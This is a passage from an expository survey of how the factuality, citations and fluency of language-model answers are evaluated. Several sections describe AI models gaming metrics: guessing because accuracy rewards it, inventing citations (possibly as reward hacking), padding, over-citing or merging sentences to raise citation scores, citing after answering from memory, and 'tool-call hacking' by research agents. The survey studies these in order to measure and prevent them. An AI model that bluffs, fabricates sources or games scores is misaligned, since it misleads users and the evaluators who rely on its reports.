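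Their remedy, D-FActScore, changes the verification step. It first groups the claims that a reader without prior knowledge would take to be about one person. It then finds the Wikipedia page that best fits the group and checks every claim in the group against that page alone. If the swimmer's page is the best match for the Hanley biography, the date of death now counts as unsupported.

Chiang and Lee collected 500 names, each shared by several people on Wikipedia, and gave each model five retrieved passages per name. Human annotators scored 100 biographies from each of three models using both scoring methods.

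| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3 | 92.1 |
| Llama-13b-chat | 94.8 | 78.4 |
| Tulu-v2-13b | 91.9 | 83.2 |

Llama ranks above Tulu on FActScore and below it on D-FActScore. Chiang and Lee read the outputs and found that Llama was good at copying sentences from the passages, which earns a high FActScore, while Tulu copied less but was better at the harder part of the task, keeping the people distinct.

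The size of the drop depends on the choice of names, and most requests for a biography are not about someone with a famous namesake. But models also handle other ambiguous questions poorly. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), only 27 of 471 attempted answers to questions that left out needed context mentioned the gap or stated an assumption, and 52.0% of such answers were wrong.

D-FActScore also has an automatic version, which gives Llama 86.4, eight points more than the human annotators did. Neither version catches false connections between claims about the same thing. In Chiang and Lee's example, a sentence connects two true claims by saying that Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain.

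### Short questions and the option to decline

The answer to a question such as "In what year did Dick Hanley die?" doesn't need to be split into claims. It is right, wrong or missing, and the difficulty is deciding how to score missing answers.

Suppose three systems take a test of 100 questions. X answers all of them and gets 60 right. Y answers 50 and gets 45 right. Z answers one, correctly. The table compares them on plain accuracy and on two measures from *Don't Hallucinate, Abstain* (2024), a paper on when models should decline to answer. The first measure is accuracy on attempted questions. The second is effective reliability, which is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the total number of questions.

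| System | Right | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy | Accuracy on attempted questions | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| Y | 45 | 5 | 50 | 45% | 90% | 40% |
| Z | 1 | 0 | 99 | 1% | 100% | 1% |

Each measure has a different winner. X has the highest accuracy, although two in five of its answers are wrong. Z has the highest accuracy on attempted questions but is useless. Y scores highest when each error subtracts a point, and most people who need reliable answers would probably prefer it too.

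That ranking depends on the size of the penalty. Y overtakes X once the penalty exceeds about 0.43 points per error. At 9 points per error, Y's total is $45 - 45 = 0$ and Z wins with a single point. A heavy penalty therefore rewards silence again, even over a system whose answers are right 90% of the time.

### Why accuracy rewards guessing

Accuracy scoring gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for everything else. A guess with a probability $q$ of being right earns $q$ points on average, and "I don't know" earns none, so guessing is better however small $q$ is. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, base their explanation of false answers on this calculation.

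Their argument begins with pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Some facts follow no pattern and appear too rarely to learn. They show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model fresh from pretraining can be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach it to admit ignorance, but accuracy tests discourage this. If two models have the same knowledge, but one declines when unsure and the other guesses, the guesser will score higher on every test of accuracy. Developers use such tests to choose data, methods and finished models, so selection can favor bluffing without anyone intending it.

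Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know." The exception, WildBench, has a language model rate answers from 1 to 10. Its instructions suggest a 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help the user and a 5 or 6 for a fair reply with factual errors, so a wrong guess may still score higher than "I don't know." Kalai and colleagues conclude that adding another specialized test for false answers will not help much while the main benchmarks keep rewarding them.

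*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version of the work published in *Nature* in April 2026, gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined to answer the rest. o4-mini has the higher accuracy, but subtracting a point for each error gives it a score of -56.2, against -4.8 for GPT-5-mini. When the prompt told both models to always give their best guess, GPT-5-mini answered 21.8% correctly and o4-mini 20.2%, so o4-mini's earlier lead in accuracy came from guessing more often.

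The proposed remedy is to penalize errors and to state the penalty in the question. If an error costs $L$ points, a guess earns $q - (1-q)L$ on average, which is positive only when

$$q > t = \frac{L}{1+L}.$$

A penalty of 1 for a wrong answer makes guessing worthwhile above 50% confidence, a penalty of 3 above 75%, and a penalty of 9 above 90%. A model that takes the penalty into account can guess when it is low and abstain when it is high.

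Kalai and colleagues tested the idea with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They added a safeguard in which the model answers twice and declines if the two answers disagree. Under ordinary accuracy, the safeguard lowered all four models' scores, with Gemini's falling from 0.71 to 0.61 and Grok's from 0.49 to 0.36. When the question stated a scoring rule equivalent to a one-point penalty for wrong answers, the safeguard raised all four scores. GPT-5's, for example, rose from 0.18 to 0.30.

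The same experiment suggests that the penalty matters more than announcing it. Scoring the ordinary answers with an unannounced one-point penalty also favored the safeguard in all four cases, and GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.28. Stating the penalty, however, lets one model do well under several penalties, or none, so a developer no longer has to trade accuracy for caution.

The calculation about guessing is hard to dispute, but how much of real models' behavior it explains is less certain. Kalai and colleagues show that measuring accuracy would count against a safeguard, but they don't show that any developer dropped one for this reason. Their own example points the other way, since OpenAI released GPT-5-mini after o4-mini even though the newer model was less accurate on SimpleQA. They also concede that people rarely state a penalty for wrong answers when they ask questions. A model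 could learn to be careful when a prompt mentions penalties and keep guessing in ordinary conversation.

Sorting answers into right, wrong and declined is crude. A date off by a day counts the same as one off by a century, and "I think it was 1970" falls between an answer and a refusal. Giving credit for such hedges would be risky because a model could attach one to everything, and at present they carry little information. In *Wrong with Confidence*, 75.3% of wrong answers had no hedge at all. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, so treating every hedge as a refusal would discard many correct answers.

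### Results from a benchmark that penalizes errors

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), at the testing company Artificial Analysis, put a penalty into practice in *AA-Omniscience*. The benchmark has 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics, from law to software. Models answer without any search tools, after an instruction to answer only if confident. With $c$ correct, $p$ partly correct, $i$ incorrect and $a$ declined answers, the main score is

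$$100 \cdot \frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}.$$

In November 2025, only three of 36 models had a main score above zero. GPT-5 and Grok 4 were the most accurate, at 39%, but Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest main score, 4.8, with an accuracy of 36%. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that declined every question would have scored 0 and come fourth. The most cautious real model still attempted 42% of the questions.

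Scores rose quickly in 2026, but the most accurate model did not always rank first. In April, Artificial Analysis listed GPT-5.5 first on accuracy with 57% but third on the main score with 20, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with 33 and Claude Opus 4.7 with 26. In October the company removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most scores. On the revised test, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable has the highest accuracy, 68%, but its scores imply that it answers about 22% of the questions wrong. The figures for Gemini 4 Carbon imply about 59% right and 5% wrong. A model that declined every question would still score 0, which is now far behind the leaders.

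The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate, $i/(p+i+a)$, which is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not get right. Used alone, this rate favors models that decline to answer. Z, which declined 99 of its 100 questions, has a rate of 0%, while Y has 9%. In September 2026, the lowest rate that Artificial Analysis reported was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that was not among the leaders on accuracy or the main score. On the revised test, Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, 4%, but it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly, because it is not in the top three on the main score.

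### What an evaluator has to state

A factuality score is hard to interpret without knowing what evidence the claims were checked against. Mistral's ordinary biographies had a precision of 54.0% under FActScore, which uses Wikipedia, and 61.7% under SAFE, which uses web search. The date of the evidence matters too. A 2018 copy of Wikipedia supports the claim that Michael Collins is a retired astronaut, but a current search does not, because he died in 2021.

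The value of $K$ can determine which answer scores higher. With $K = 20$, a concise answer with 18 claims, all supported, scores 0.95, and a long one with 50 supported claims out of 75 scores 0.80. With $K = 60$, they score 0.46 and 0.74. An evaluator should therefore choose $K$ before seeing the results, based on how long readers want such answers to be.

An empty answer makes no claims, so its precision is $0/0$, which is undefined. If a model declines nine questions out of ten and makes only true claims in the tenth, its average precision is 100% when the evaluator leaves out the empty answers and 10% when they count as zero. Counting them as zero makes the metric harder to game, but it is unfair when a question has no good answer, such as one about a person who never existed. Core makes this choice matter more because it can remove every claim from a vacuous answer.

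Core has an optional relevance filter that gives a claim zero weight if the sentence it came from is irrelevant, so the claim isn't counted. This would stop the twenty true statements about Paris from earning credit, but it would also remove false statements from the count. The precision of an answer with 18 supported claims on the subject and 12 false ones off it would rise from 0.60 to 1.00. Counting off-topic claims in the total but giving them no credit prevents this, though it also lowers the scores of answers with harmless asides.

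A statement can also be relevant without being important. In *LFQA-E*, a benchmark of long answers, Fan, Ling and colleagues (2026) give the example of someone asking why drinking water does not make kidney stone pain worse. One reply describes being in the hospital with a kidney stone, which is on the subject but does not answer the question. Fan and colleagues tested 17 automatic methods on choosing the better of two answers, given an expert-checked reference. The best method agreed with the human verdict 60.9% of the time on average, compared with 79.9% for human experts.

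## Measuring whether the cited sources support the answer

A factuality score depends on evidence the evaluator chose. A citation puts the evidence in the answer, so a reader can check a statement without trusting the model or the evaluator.

A citation can fail in four ways. Suppose an answer says that chlorophyll breaks down in autumn and links to a web page. The page may not exist. It may exist but not support the statement, perhaps because it is about pruning. It may support the statement but be an unreliable source, such as an advertisement for lawn fertilizer. Or the page may be reliable and support the statement, but the model may have written the sentence from memory and added the link afterward. Most citation scores, including ALCE's, test only whether the source supports the statement.

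A system's citations can improve on one measure while getting worse on another. In *LegalCiteTrust*, a benchmark of Chinese legal research reports, Li, Xie and colleagues (2026) judge separately whether a cited law or case exists, whether the report describes it accurately, and whether it supports the point at hand. For example, a report may cite a real statute but leave out a condition that limits it. When Li and colleagues gave a Qwen model search tools for statutes and cases, its score for how much legal evidence it supplied rose from 0.32 to 0.49, but its score for whether the citations supported the point fell from 0.91 to 0.88.

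### Attributable to identified sources

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard definition of support. A statement $s$ is attributable to identified sources if the system supplies a set of passages $P$ and an ordinary listener would accept the sentence "According to $P$, $s$" with a chosen level of confidence.

The evaluator has to know what the statement means in context. In an example from Rashkin and colleagues, a user asks about George Harrison's first solo album and then how old he was when it came out. The system replies, "he was 25 years old." The evaluator first expands this to "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released." A Wikipedia passage gives his date of birth, February 25, 1943, and the album's release date, November 1968. It doesn't state his age, but the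 calculation is easy enough that Rashkin and colleagues count the statement as attributable. The evaluator must also specify the time at which the statement is being judged, since "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" was false in 2010 but is true now.

The definition of attributable deliberately leaves out truth. Suppose a gardening website repeats the myth that frost turns leaves red. An answer that repeats this false claim and cites the website is still attributable, because the claim does appear on the website.

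A statement can also be true but unsupported by the source it cites. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) checked the generated answers that Google shows above its search results against the pages they cite. Nearly half of the claims on climate topics were unsupported, and most of these were in answers about the weather. Google takes temperatures and wind speeds from a live data feed, so the numbers may well have been right, but the text of the cited pages did not contain them.

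### Invented sources

The easiest thing to check about a cited source is whether it exists. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested the web addresses that ten systems from 2024 and 2025 had cited in answers to research questions. Two of the systems were research agents, which run many searches and write a long report from the results. If an address did not work, the researchers looked for an old copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of the web, and counted the address as invented if they found none.

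By this rule, each system invented between 3.0% and 13.3% of the addresses it cited. The figures are approximate because the archive misses some real pages. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research had the highest rate, even though it cited the most addresses (113 per question) and had a top score for report quality. OpenAI's research agent cited 41 per question and invented 3.5% of them.

Invented addresses are easy to remove. When Rao and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 a tool for testing addresses, the share of broken ones in its answers fell from 16.0% to 0.6%. However, the tool does not check the page's content, so a model could pass the test by linking to any page that loads.

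Why models invent sources is less clear. The simplest explanation is that a model doesn't know a real reference and writes a plausible one. Another is that training rewards answers that look well sourced, and a fake reference looks as good as a real one to anyone who doesn't check. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) tested the second explanation with preregistered hypotheses and analysis.

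The study used 900 questions, divided equally among US federal case law, academic research and medicine. In each field, 100 questions had well-known sources, 100 had real but rarely cited ones, and 100 had no correct source. Twelve checkpoints, or saved versions of models with openly available weights, answered the questions without search tools. Each of three model families included a base model, trained only to predict text, and a version saved after each of three stages of post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant.

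Every checkpoint answered every question under four prompts. One contained only the question, one added a request for at least two citations, one added that admitting uncertainty was better than guessing, and one added a request for a long answer but did not mention sources. This produced 43,200 answers containing 40,840 citations. Software looked up the citations in databases, and a language model with web search checked those the databases did not confirm. The table gives the estimated share of answers with at least one fake citation.

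| Models | Question only | Asked for citations | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 9.0% | 0.8% | −8.3 points |
| Post-trained | 34.2% | 73.7% | +39.5 points |

The two changes differ by 47.8 points, an interaction far too large to be due to chance. Answer length does not explain the difference, because post-trained models fabricated 28 points more often when asked for citations than when asked for a long answer.

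Base models mostly stopped citing anything when asked for citations, so the drop among them is not a sign of honesty. The drop also did not occur in every base model. Naboulsi later added three checkpoints, including a fourth base model, Qwen2.5-72B, whose fabrication rate rose from 47.8% to 71.7% when the prompt asked for citations. With all fifteen checkpoints, the interaction was 41.5 points.

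Post-training also raised fabrication overall. On questions with rarely cited sources, the rate rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% after the final stage. Naboulsi had predicted that the rise would be steepest on these questions because a real source exists but the model probably can't recall it, making it most likely to invent one. The rise was not significantly steeper than on questions with well-known sources, but twelve checkpoints gave the study only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. With fifteen checkpoints, the chance was 83%, and the estimated rise was slightly less steep on questions with rarely cited sources.

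In a further experiment, Naboulsi tested whether a careless evaluator would reward the behavior. He trained a simple preference model on four surface features: the number of citations, their format, the plausibility of the author names, and the plausibility of the venues. The model had no information about whether the sources existed. When it compared a base model's answer with a post-trained model's answer to the same question, it preferred the post-trained model's answer 86% of the time. This fell to 51.6% when both answers had the same number of citations, so the preference depended almost entirely on citation count.

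The study's answer to the question in its title is "possibly, but not proven." Post-trained models are better at following instructions, and a model that obeys a request for sources when it can't look any up will invent some, even if training never rewarded fake ones. Most of the rise came in the first stage of post-training, in which models imitate example answers without any explicit reward, so the reward explanation is less likely. Settling the question would require an experiment that changes the reward.

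The direction of the results is more certain than their size. In a sample that Naboulsi labeled by hand, only about four in five of the checking model's "fabricated" verdicts were right, and no second person confirmed the labels. The checking model also began to call citations fake more readily partway through the study. The originally registered analysis, which doesn't include a later correction for fakes that database checks had counted as real, gives an interaction of 33.5 points. The study tested no closed models, so its rates are weak evidence about the leading assistants, which can also search.

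### Cheap ways to raise a citation score

A model that cites only real pages can still raise its score without giving a better answer, most simply by copying a source. No citation measure detects this, because the source exists, it supports every word, and the model did use it. ALCE used fluency and correctness scores to catch two ways of cheating by copying.

Another trick is to cite many sources for every statement, in the hope that one of them supports it. This works under any rule that, like ALCE's citation recall, joins the cited passages before checking whether they support the statement. ALCE limits the trick by allowing at most three passages per statement and by scoring citation precision. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) introduces measures better suited to research agents, which often list dozens of sources. It builds two grids for each answer, with a row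 for every statement and a column for every source. One grid marks which sources each statement cites, and the other marks which sources support it, according to a language model that compares the statement with each page.

Citation accuracy is the share of citations that are confirmed in the second grid. Source necessity is the smallest number of sources that would cover every supported statement, divided by the number of sources listed. Suppose an answer makes four statements and cites the same five sources for each. One source supports two of the statements, another supports the other two, and the remaining three support nothing. Every statement has support, but the extra citations lower citation accuracy to 4/20 and source necessity to 2/5. A third measure, citation thoroughness, is the share of all supporting links between statements and sources that the answer cites. Here it is 4/4,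 so an evaluation that used only this measure would give the answer a perfect score despite the extra citations.

A model can also attach its citations to trivial statements. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question about how long Gabby was in a coma in *The Choice*. The answer attaches five citations to the words "novel" and "the choice", and none to "three months", the fact the user asked for. This answer could still get a perfect score on a metric that averages over citations.

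ALCE would check the whole sentence, including the three months, but a model can still raise its score by adding separate, trivial sentences with good citations. If an answer consists of one unsupported sentence, adding four well-sourced restatements of the question raises its citation recall from 0/1 to 4/5. Claim recall reveals this padding because the restatements contain none of the expected claims. DeepTRACE makes padding less effective by dropping statements that do not help answer the question before it counts the unsupported ones.

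Saying very little has a similar effect. Farui, a Chinese legal assistant, had the most trustworthy citations of the seven systems in *LegalCiteTrust*'s main comparison. But it scored only 0.40 for covering the required points, while every other system scored at least 0.84.

Merging statements works when each sentence counts as one statement. An answer with two supported sentences and two unsupported ones has a citation recall of 2/4. If the model joins the unsupported ones into a single long sentence, recall rises to 2/3 and the content stays the same. (Joining an unsupported sentence to a supported one would backfire, since the whole sentence would then fail.)

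Splitting sentences into claims brings the score back to 2/4. In *How Well Do Large Language Models Truly Ground?*, Lee, Joo and colleagues (2023) measure the share of an answer's claims that the source supports and the share of the source's essential facts that the answer includes, then combine the two into an F1 score. This penalizes an accurate summary of a job applicant's résumé that leaves out an important qualification. The best score in their main comparison was 65.7 out of 100, for a version of GPT-3.5. Lee and colleagues also found that models could give the right answer and still score badly.

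Finally, a system can write the answer first and attach sources afterward. Such answers scored low on ALCE's citation recall, but only because the program that attached the passages rarely found one that supported the statement. With better search, the program might find full support for every statement, and no test of support could then distinguish the result from an answer based on those sources.

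### Whether the source is reliable

In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) compared the pages cited in Google's AI Overviews with the first five ordinary search results for the same health questions. They scored each page on six criteria from standard checklists for health websites, such as whether it names a qualified author, discloses funding and gives dates. The Overviews' sources scored lower on four of the six. The Overviews also cited more commercial health sites and fewer pages from governments and academic hospitals.

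These scores are proxies too. A website's owner can add a doctor's name and a date without improving the advice, and has a reason to do so if search assistants choose sources by such signs.

In one study of other assistants, described in the survey *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), between 71.4% and 86.3% of sources were credible, depending on the assistant and the topic. A newer concern is that assistants may cite text written by other models. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) collected 26,266 different sources cited by ChatGPT, Copilot, Perplexity and Gemini. According to the survey, a detector labeled about 16% of the 19,154 readable pages as AI-generated. Detectors make mistakes, and a generated page can be accurate, but a page that a model wrote from memory is weak evidence for another model's answer.

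### Whether the model used the source

A citation is faithful if the model relied on the cited source when it produced the statement. Wallat and colleagues illustrate this with the question of Germany's capital. A system retrieves one document that says the capital is Berlin and another that says Berlin has the best nightlife. One model takes its answer from the first document and cites it. Another produces the answer from its training, then looks for a document that agrees and cites the same one. Their answers are identical, but only the first model's citation is faithful. Wallat and colleagues call the second model's behavior post-rationalization.

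Under their definition, a citation is faithful if the system retrieved the cited document and the document both supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. The last condition is hard to test because the answer looks the same whether or not the document affected it. An evaluator has to change the documents and check whether the statement changes.

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a model that Cohere trained to answer from retrieved documents. They took short phrases for which the model had cited a source, such as "Emperor penguin", added them to the end of other documents, and asked the same questions again. A bare phrase gives no information, so a model that answers from its sources should not cite a document because of it. The model cited the altered document for the phrase in 12% of cases with random documents, 57% with documents it had originally marked as relevant but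 not cited, and 55% with documents it had originally cited for something else.

They conclude in their abstract that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness, but the experiment supports that figure only for doctored documents, not for citations in ordinary answers. The gap between 12% and 57% also suggests that the model used a document's topic as well as matching words. Still, the result shows that a model trained to cite often attaches citations by shallow matching. A later study by van Dort and Heuss, described in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026), supports this. They traced the internal workings of a model that answers from retrieved passages and found that its decision to add a citation was separable from whether the cited passage was the source of the statement.

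Readers who open every link may not care whether the model relied on the cited page, because they can check whether the page supports the statement. Faithfulness matters more to readers who cannot easily check, for instance because the source is a long legal judgment. It also matters when the model's memory conflicts with the evidence, because a model that looks for support after settling on an answer is likely to pass over a document that contradicts the answer.

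Lee and colleagues created such disagreements by having annotators rewrite well-known facts in Wikipedia passages, so that an answer from memory would no longer match the text. The models' scores fell by 4.7 points on average, probably because the models sometimes relied on memory instead of the text.

*Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) builds a similar test into the training of research agents. These agents usually earn rewards for using the search tools in the correct format and for giving the right final answer. An agent can earn both by running a search, ignoring the results and answering from memory. Ma and colleagues call this tool-call hacking.

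Their agent must say after each search whether the results were helpful and, if so, list the passages it is relying on. Let $q$ be the probability that it answers "yes." The training program replaces the listed passages with text on an unrelated topic and measures the probability again, as $q'$. The agent's reward for that step is

$$q - q'.$$

If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.2, the agent receives a reward of 0.7. If the agent would have said "yes" whatever the passages contained, it receives no reward. When the agent originally said "no", the program adds a passage that seems relevant, and the reward is $q' - q$ instead. The agent also receives rewards for valid citations, for an answer that the cited evidence supports and, increasingly as training goes on, for a correct answer.

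On seven sets of questions, the trained agent gave more correct answers than an agent with the same tools but ordinary rewards. On HotpotQA, for example, a judge model scored the trained agent 67.2 and the other 61.7. Ma and colleagues tested faithfulness more directly by replacing search results with the single word "content." The ordinary agent wrote that it had found the information and continued, while the trained agent wrote that the results were no help and tried another tool. Ma and colleagues describe this contrast as consistent but give only one example.

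The program bases the reward on a comparison of the agent's verdicts on the passages, and does not check whether the final answer changes. An agent could therefore learn to notice text on the wrong topic and still answer from memory. The planted passages also do not have to be true, so the reward encourages the agent to trust anything that looks relevant and is a poor guard against unreliable sources.

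### Audits of deployed systems

Agnoli and colleagues sent 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026 and got 3,474 usable AI Overviews. They could check 12,175 cited statements with an automatic classifier and, after correcting for its errors, estimated that the cited pages supported 56.7% of them. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped their head, and the Overview said to keep the child awake, which none of the cited pages advised. Of all statements, 20.8% were factual claims with no citation. Overviews cited no sources more often when the question was high-risk (17.6%) than when it was low-risk (6.4%).

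*Measuring Google AI Overviews* reports a much lower rate for the same product. Of 98,020 claims in 7,491 Overviews, 11.0% were not consistent with the cited pages. Most of these, 7.0% of all claims, did not appear in any cited page. A cited page contradicted 2.7%, and the cited pages disagreed with one another about 1.4%.

Much of the gap probably comes from the questions, because Agnoli and colleagues used long, conversational health questions that are harder to answer from a single page. The checking methods also differ. The larger audit accepted support from any page cited anywhere in the Overview, so it did not count misplaced citations as errors. A rate of unsupported statements is hard to interpret without knowing the type of question and the checking method.

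Narayanan Venkit and colleagues tested nine search assistants and research agents on 303 questions in 2025. Among the research agents, the share of relevant statements that no listed source supported ranged from 12.5% for GPT-5 to 97.5% for Perplexity. YouChat's agent listed 57 sources per answer, cited about a third of them, and left 74.6% of its relevant statements unsupported.

The highest figures may be unreliable. About 15% of the pages were unreadable, and the language model's judgments of support correlated only moderately with people's (0.62). Perplexity's figure is also hard to reconcile with its citation accuracy of 58.0%. Both can be right only if nearly all its accurate citations belonged to statements that the audit had already excluded as irrelevant.

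Assistants also leave out sources that support what they say. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that 14% to 53% of claims by ChatGPT, Claude and Grok were supported only by pages that appeared in their search results but were not cited in their answers. A checker that reads only the cited pages would mark these claims as unsupported, even though the assistant had found evidence for them.

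*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that no existing benchmark traces a claim from the citation to the cited passage and then to the reliability of the source. Even a benchmark that did would not show whether the answer was right. Agnoli and colleagues had GPT-4.1 grade the Overviews against checklists written by physicians. The Overviews earned 54.2% of the points for accuracy and 21.6% of the points for completeness, and their accuracy was unrelated to how well the cited pages supported them.

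## Measuring fluency and reader preference

Fluency is how well an answer reads, whether or not it is true or well sourced. It no longer separates good systems from bad ones. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) reports that people's average fluency ratings for four search assistants ranged only from 4.40 to 4.59 out of 5. Models write better now than they did then.

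A fluency score is still useful for catching flawed answers that other measures miss. A copied passage, a paragraph that repeats itself and an answer that stops halfway can all have perfect citations. A minimum score is enough to catch them, and ALCE uses MAUVE this way.

### How MAUVE compares two sets of texts

*MAUVE* (Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) starts from two ways a model's writing can differ from people's: the model may write things that people almost never write, such as the same phrase over and over, or it may never write things that people often do. A single text can't reveal the second problem, so MAUVE scores a whole set of texts.

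1. The evaluator collects a set of human texts and a set of model texts, usually thousands of each.
2. A language model (GPT-2 Large by default) turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts.
3. A clustering program sorts all the embeddings, human and machine together, into 500 groups.
4. The evaluator counts what share of the human texts falls in each group, which gives a distribution $P$, and does the same for the model texts, which gives $Q$.
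5. MAUVE measures how far apart $P$ and $Q$ are.

The last step uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(P|R) = \sum_j P(j) \log \frac{P(j)}{R(j)}$, which is 0 when two distributions match and grows as they diverge. It is infinite if $P$ includes a group that $R$ lacks. To avoid this, MAUVE compares both distributions with a mixture of the two, $R_\lambda = \lambda P + (1-\lambda) Q$, and plots the point

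$$\left(e^{-c\,\mathrm{KL}(Q|R_\lambda)},\; e^{-c\,\mathrm{KL}(P|R_\lambda)}\right)$$

for every $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, with $c = 5$. The first coordinate falls when the model writes what people don't, and the second falls when it fails to write what people do. The score is the area under the resulting curve. It is 1 if the distributions are identical and close to 0 if they barely overlap. (ALCE reports it out of 100.)

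Suppose there are only two groups, prose and lists, and human answers are split evenly between them. A model that writes only prose has $Q = (1, 0)$ against $P = (0.5, 0.5)$. At $\lambda = 1/2$ the mixture is $(0.75, 0.25)$, the divergences are 0.29 and 0.14, and the point on the curve is $(0.24, 0.49)$. The area under the whole curve is about 0.28, which is a poor score even though each of the model's answers looks like something a person wrote.

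MAUVE detects repetition very well. When GPT-2 always picks the most likely next word, it tends to get stuck repeating itself, and its texts score 0.02. When it picks at random from the likelier words, its texts score 0.94. Pillutla and colleagues also tested deliberately fake text, which starts with random words and continues with words chosen to make the whole text as predictable as human writing. This text scored almost perfectly on an older measure based on predictability, but only 0.06 on MAUVE. Across eight versions of GPT-2, MAUVE's ranking had a correlation of 0.95 with people's ranking of how human the texts seemed.

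### Why length and style change the score

MAUVE's calculation has no separate term for grammar or clarity. The score can change whenever texts move from one group to another, and the embeddings used to group them can reflect length and format as well as wording. Pillutla and colleagues found that the score falls as GPT-2 writes longer texts. They consider this a strength of MAUVE because GPT-2 drifts off topic when it writes too much. But a current model that writes long, orderly answers could also score lower if the human answers are short.

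MAUVE's sensitivity to style helps it detect copied encyclopedia text, but can also lower the scores of clear answers with headings when the human answers are chatty paragraphs. A model that imitates the chatty style can score well even if its answers are wrong. If an evaluator embeds the answers without their questions, shuffling the answers among the questions would not change the score.

Pillutla and colleagues tested MAUVE on continuations of web pages, news articles and stories, where many different texts would be acceptable. They left tasks with a fixed reference, such as summarization, to future work. Using MAUVE on answers to questions therefore goes beyond their evidence.

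An LLM judge rates answers one at a time and needs no human texts for comparison. For example, *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-4.1 mini to rate each response from 0 to 4 for fluency (linguistic quality, coherence and readability). The judge also rates how well the response follows the instruction and how well it expresses a requested trait, such as enthusiasm. A judge like this can find one garbled answer in a thousand, which would barely affect MAUVE, but it can't detect that a thousand answers all sound alike, because it rates each one separately.

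### Useful answers with bad citations

An evaluator can ask people how useful an answer is, or which of two answers they prefer, instead of having them rate fluency. These judgments reflect everything the reader cares about, including qualities that nobody has thought to measure. But they are still a proxy, and they combine the dimensions of quality into one judgment, so a vote doesn't show whether the winning answer was more accurate, longer or just more confident.

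An audit by Liu and colleagues gave early evidence that readers can prefer answers with worse sources. In February and March 2023, they put 1,450 questions to Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. The questions included old Google searches, new Reddit posts and essay questions from the entrance exam of an Oxford college. Thirty-four trained annotators first rated each answer's fluency and usefulness, then checked its citations. On average, the citations fully supported only 51.5% of the statements, and 74.5% of the citations supported the statement they were attached to.

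| System | Fluency (1–5) | Perceived usefulness (1–5) | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 4.40 | 4.34 | 58.7% | 89.5% |
| NeevaAI | 4.43 | 4.48 | 67.6% | 72.0% |
| Perplexity | 4.51 | 4.56 | 68.7% | 72.7% |
| YouChat | 4.59 | 4.62 | 11.1% | 63.6% |

YouChat ranked first on fluency and usefulness, so anyone choosing a system by reader ratings alone would have picked it. But it ranked last on both citation measures, and its citations supported about one statement in nine.

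Citation precision and perceived usefulness had a correlation of −0.96. This is less conclusive than it sounds, because it is based on only four system averages, and the usefulness ratings span less than a third of a point. Citation recall follows this inverse pattern less closely, since Bing Chat's answers were rated the least useful but had only the third-best recall.

Liu and colleagues suspect that copying explains the correlation. Bing Chat's statements resembled their sources most closely, with a BLEU score of 44.1, compared with 22.3 for Perplexity. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied sentences about biological evolution, so its citations were accurate but its answer was unhelpful. If this explanation is right, readers disliked irrelevant answers that copying had made look well sourced, rather than preferring bad citations.

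### Two arenas, two verdicts on irrelevant citations

Larger studies compare answers in pairs. In *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025), anyone could ask a question online, read answers from two unnamed models with web search, and vote for the better one. Over seven weeks the site collected 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes on 13 models. To find out what voters favored, Miroyan and colleagues extended the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to turn pairwise votes into a ranking. It estimates the probability that model A beats model B as

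$$\sigma\left(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

where $\beta$ is a model's strength, $z_k$ is the normalized difference between the two answers on feature $k$, such as length, and $\gamma_k$ is the weight that voters seem to give that feature.

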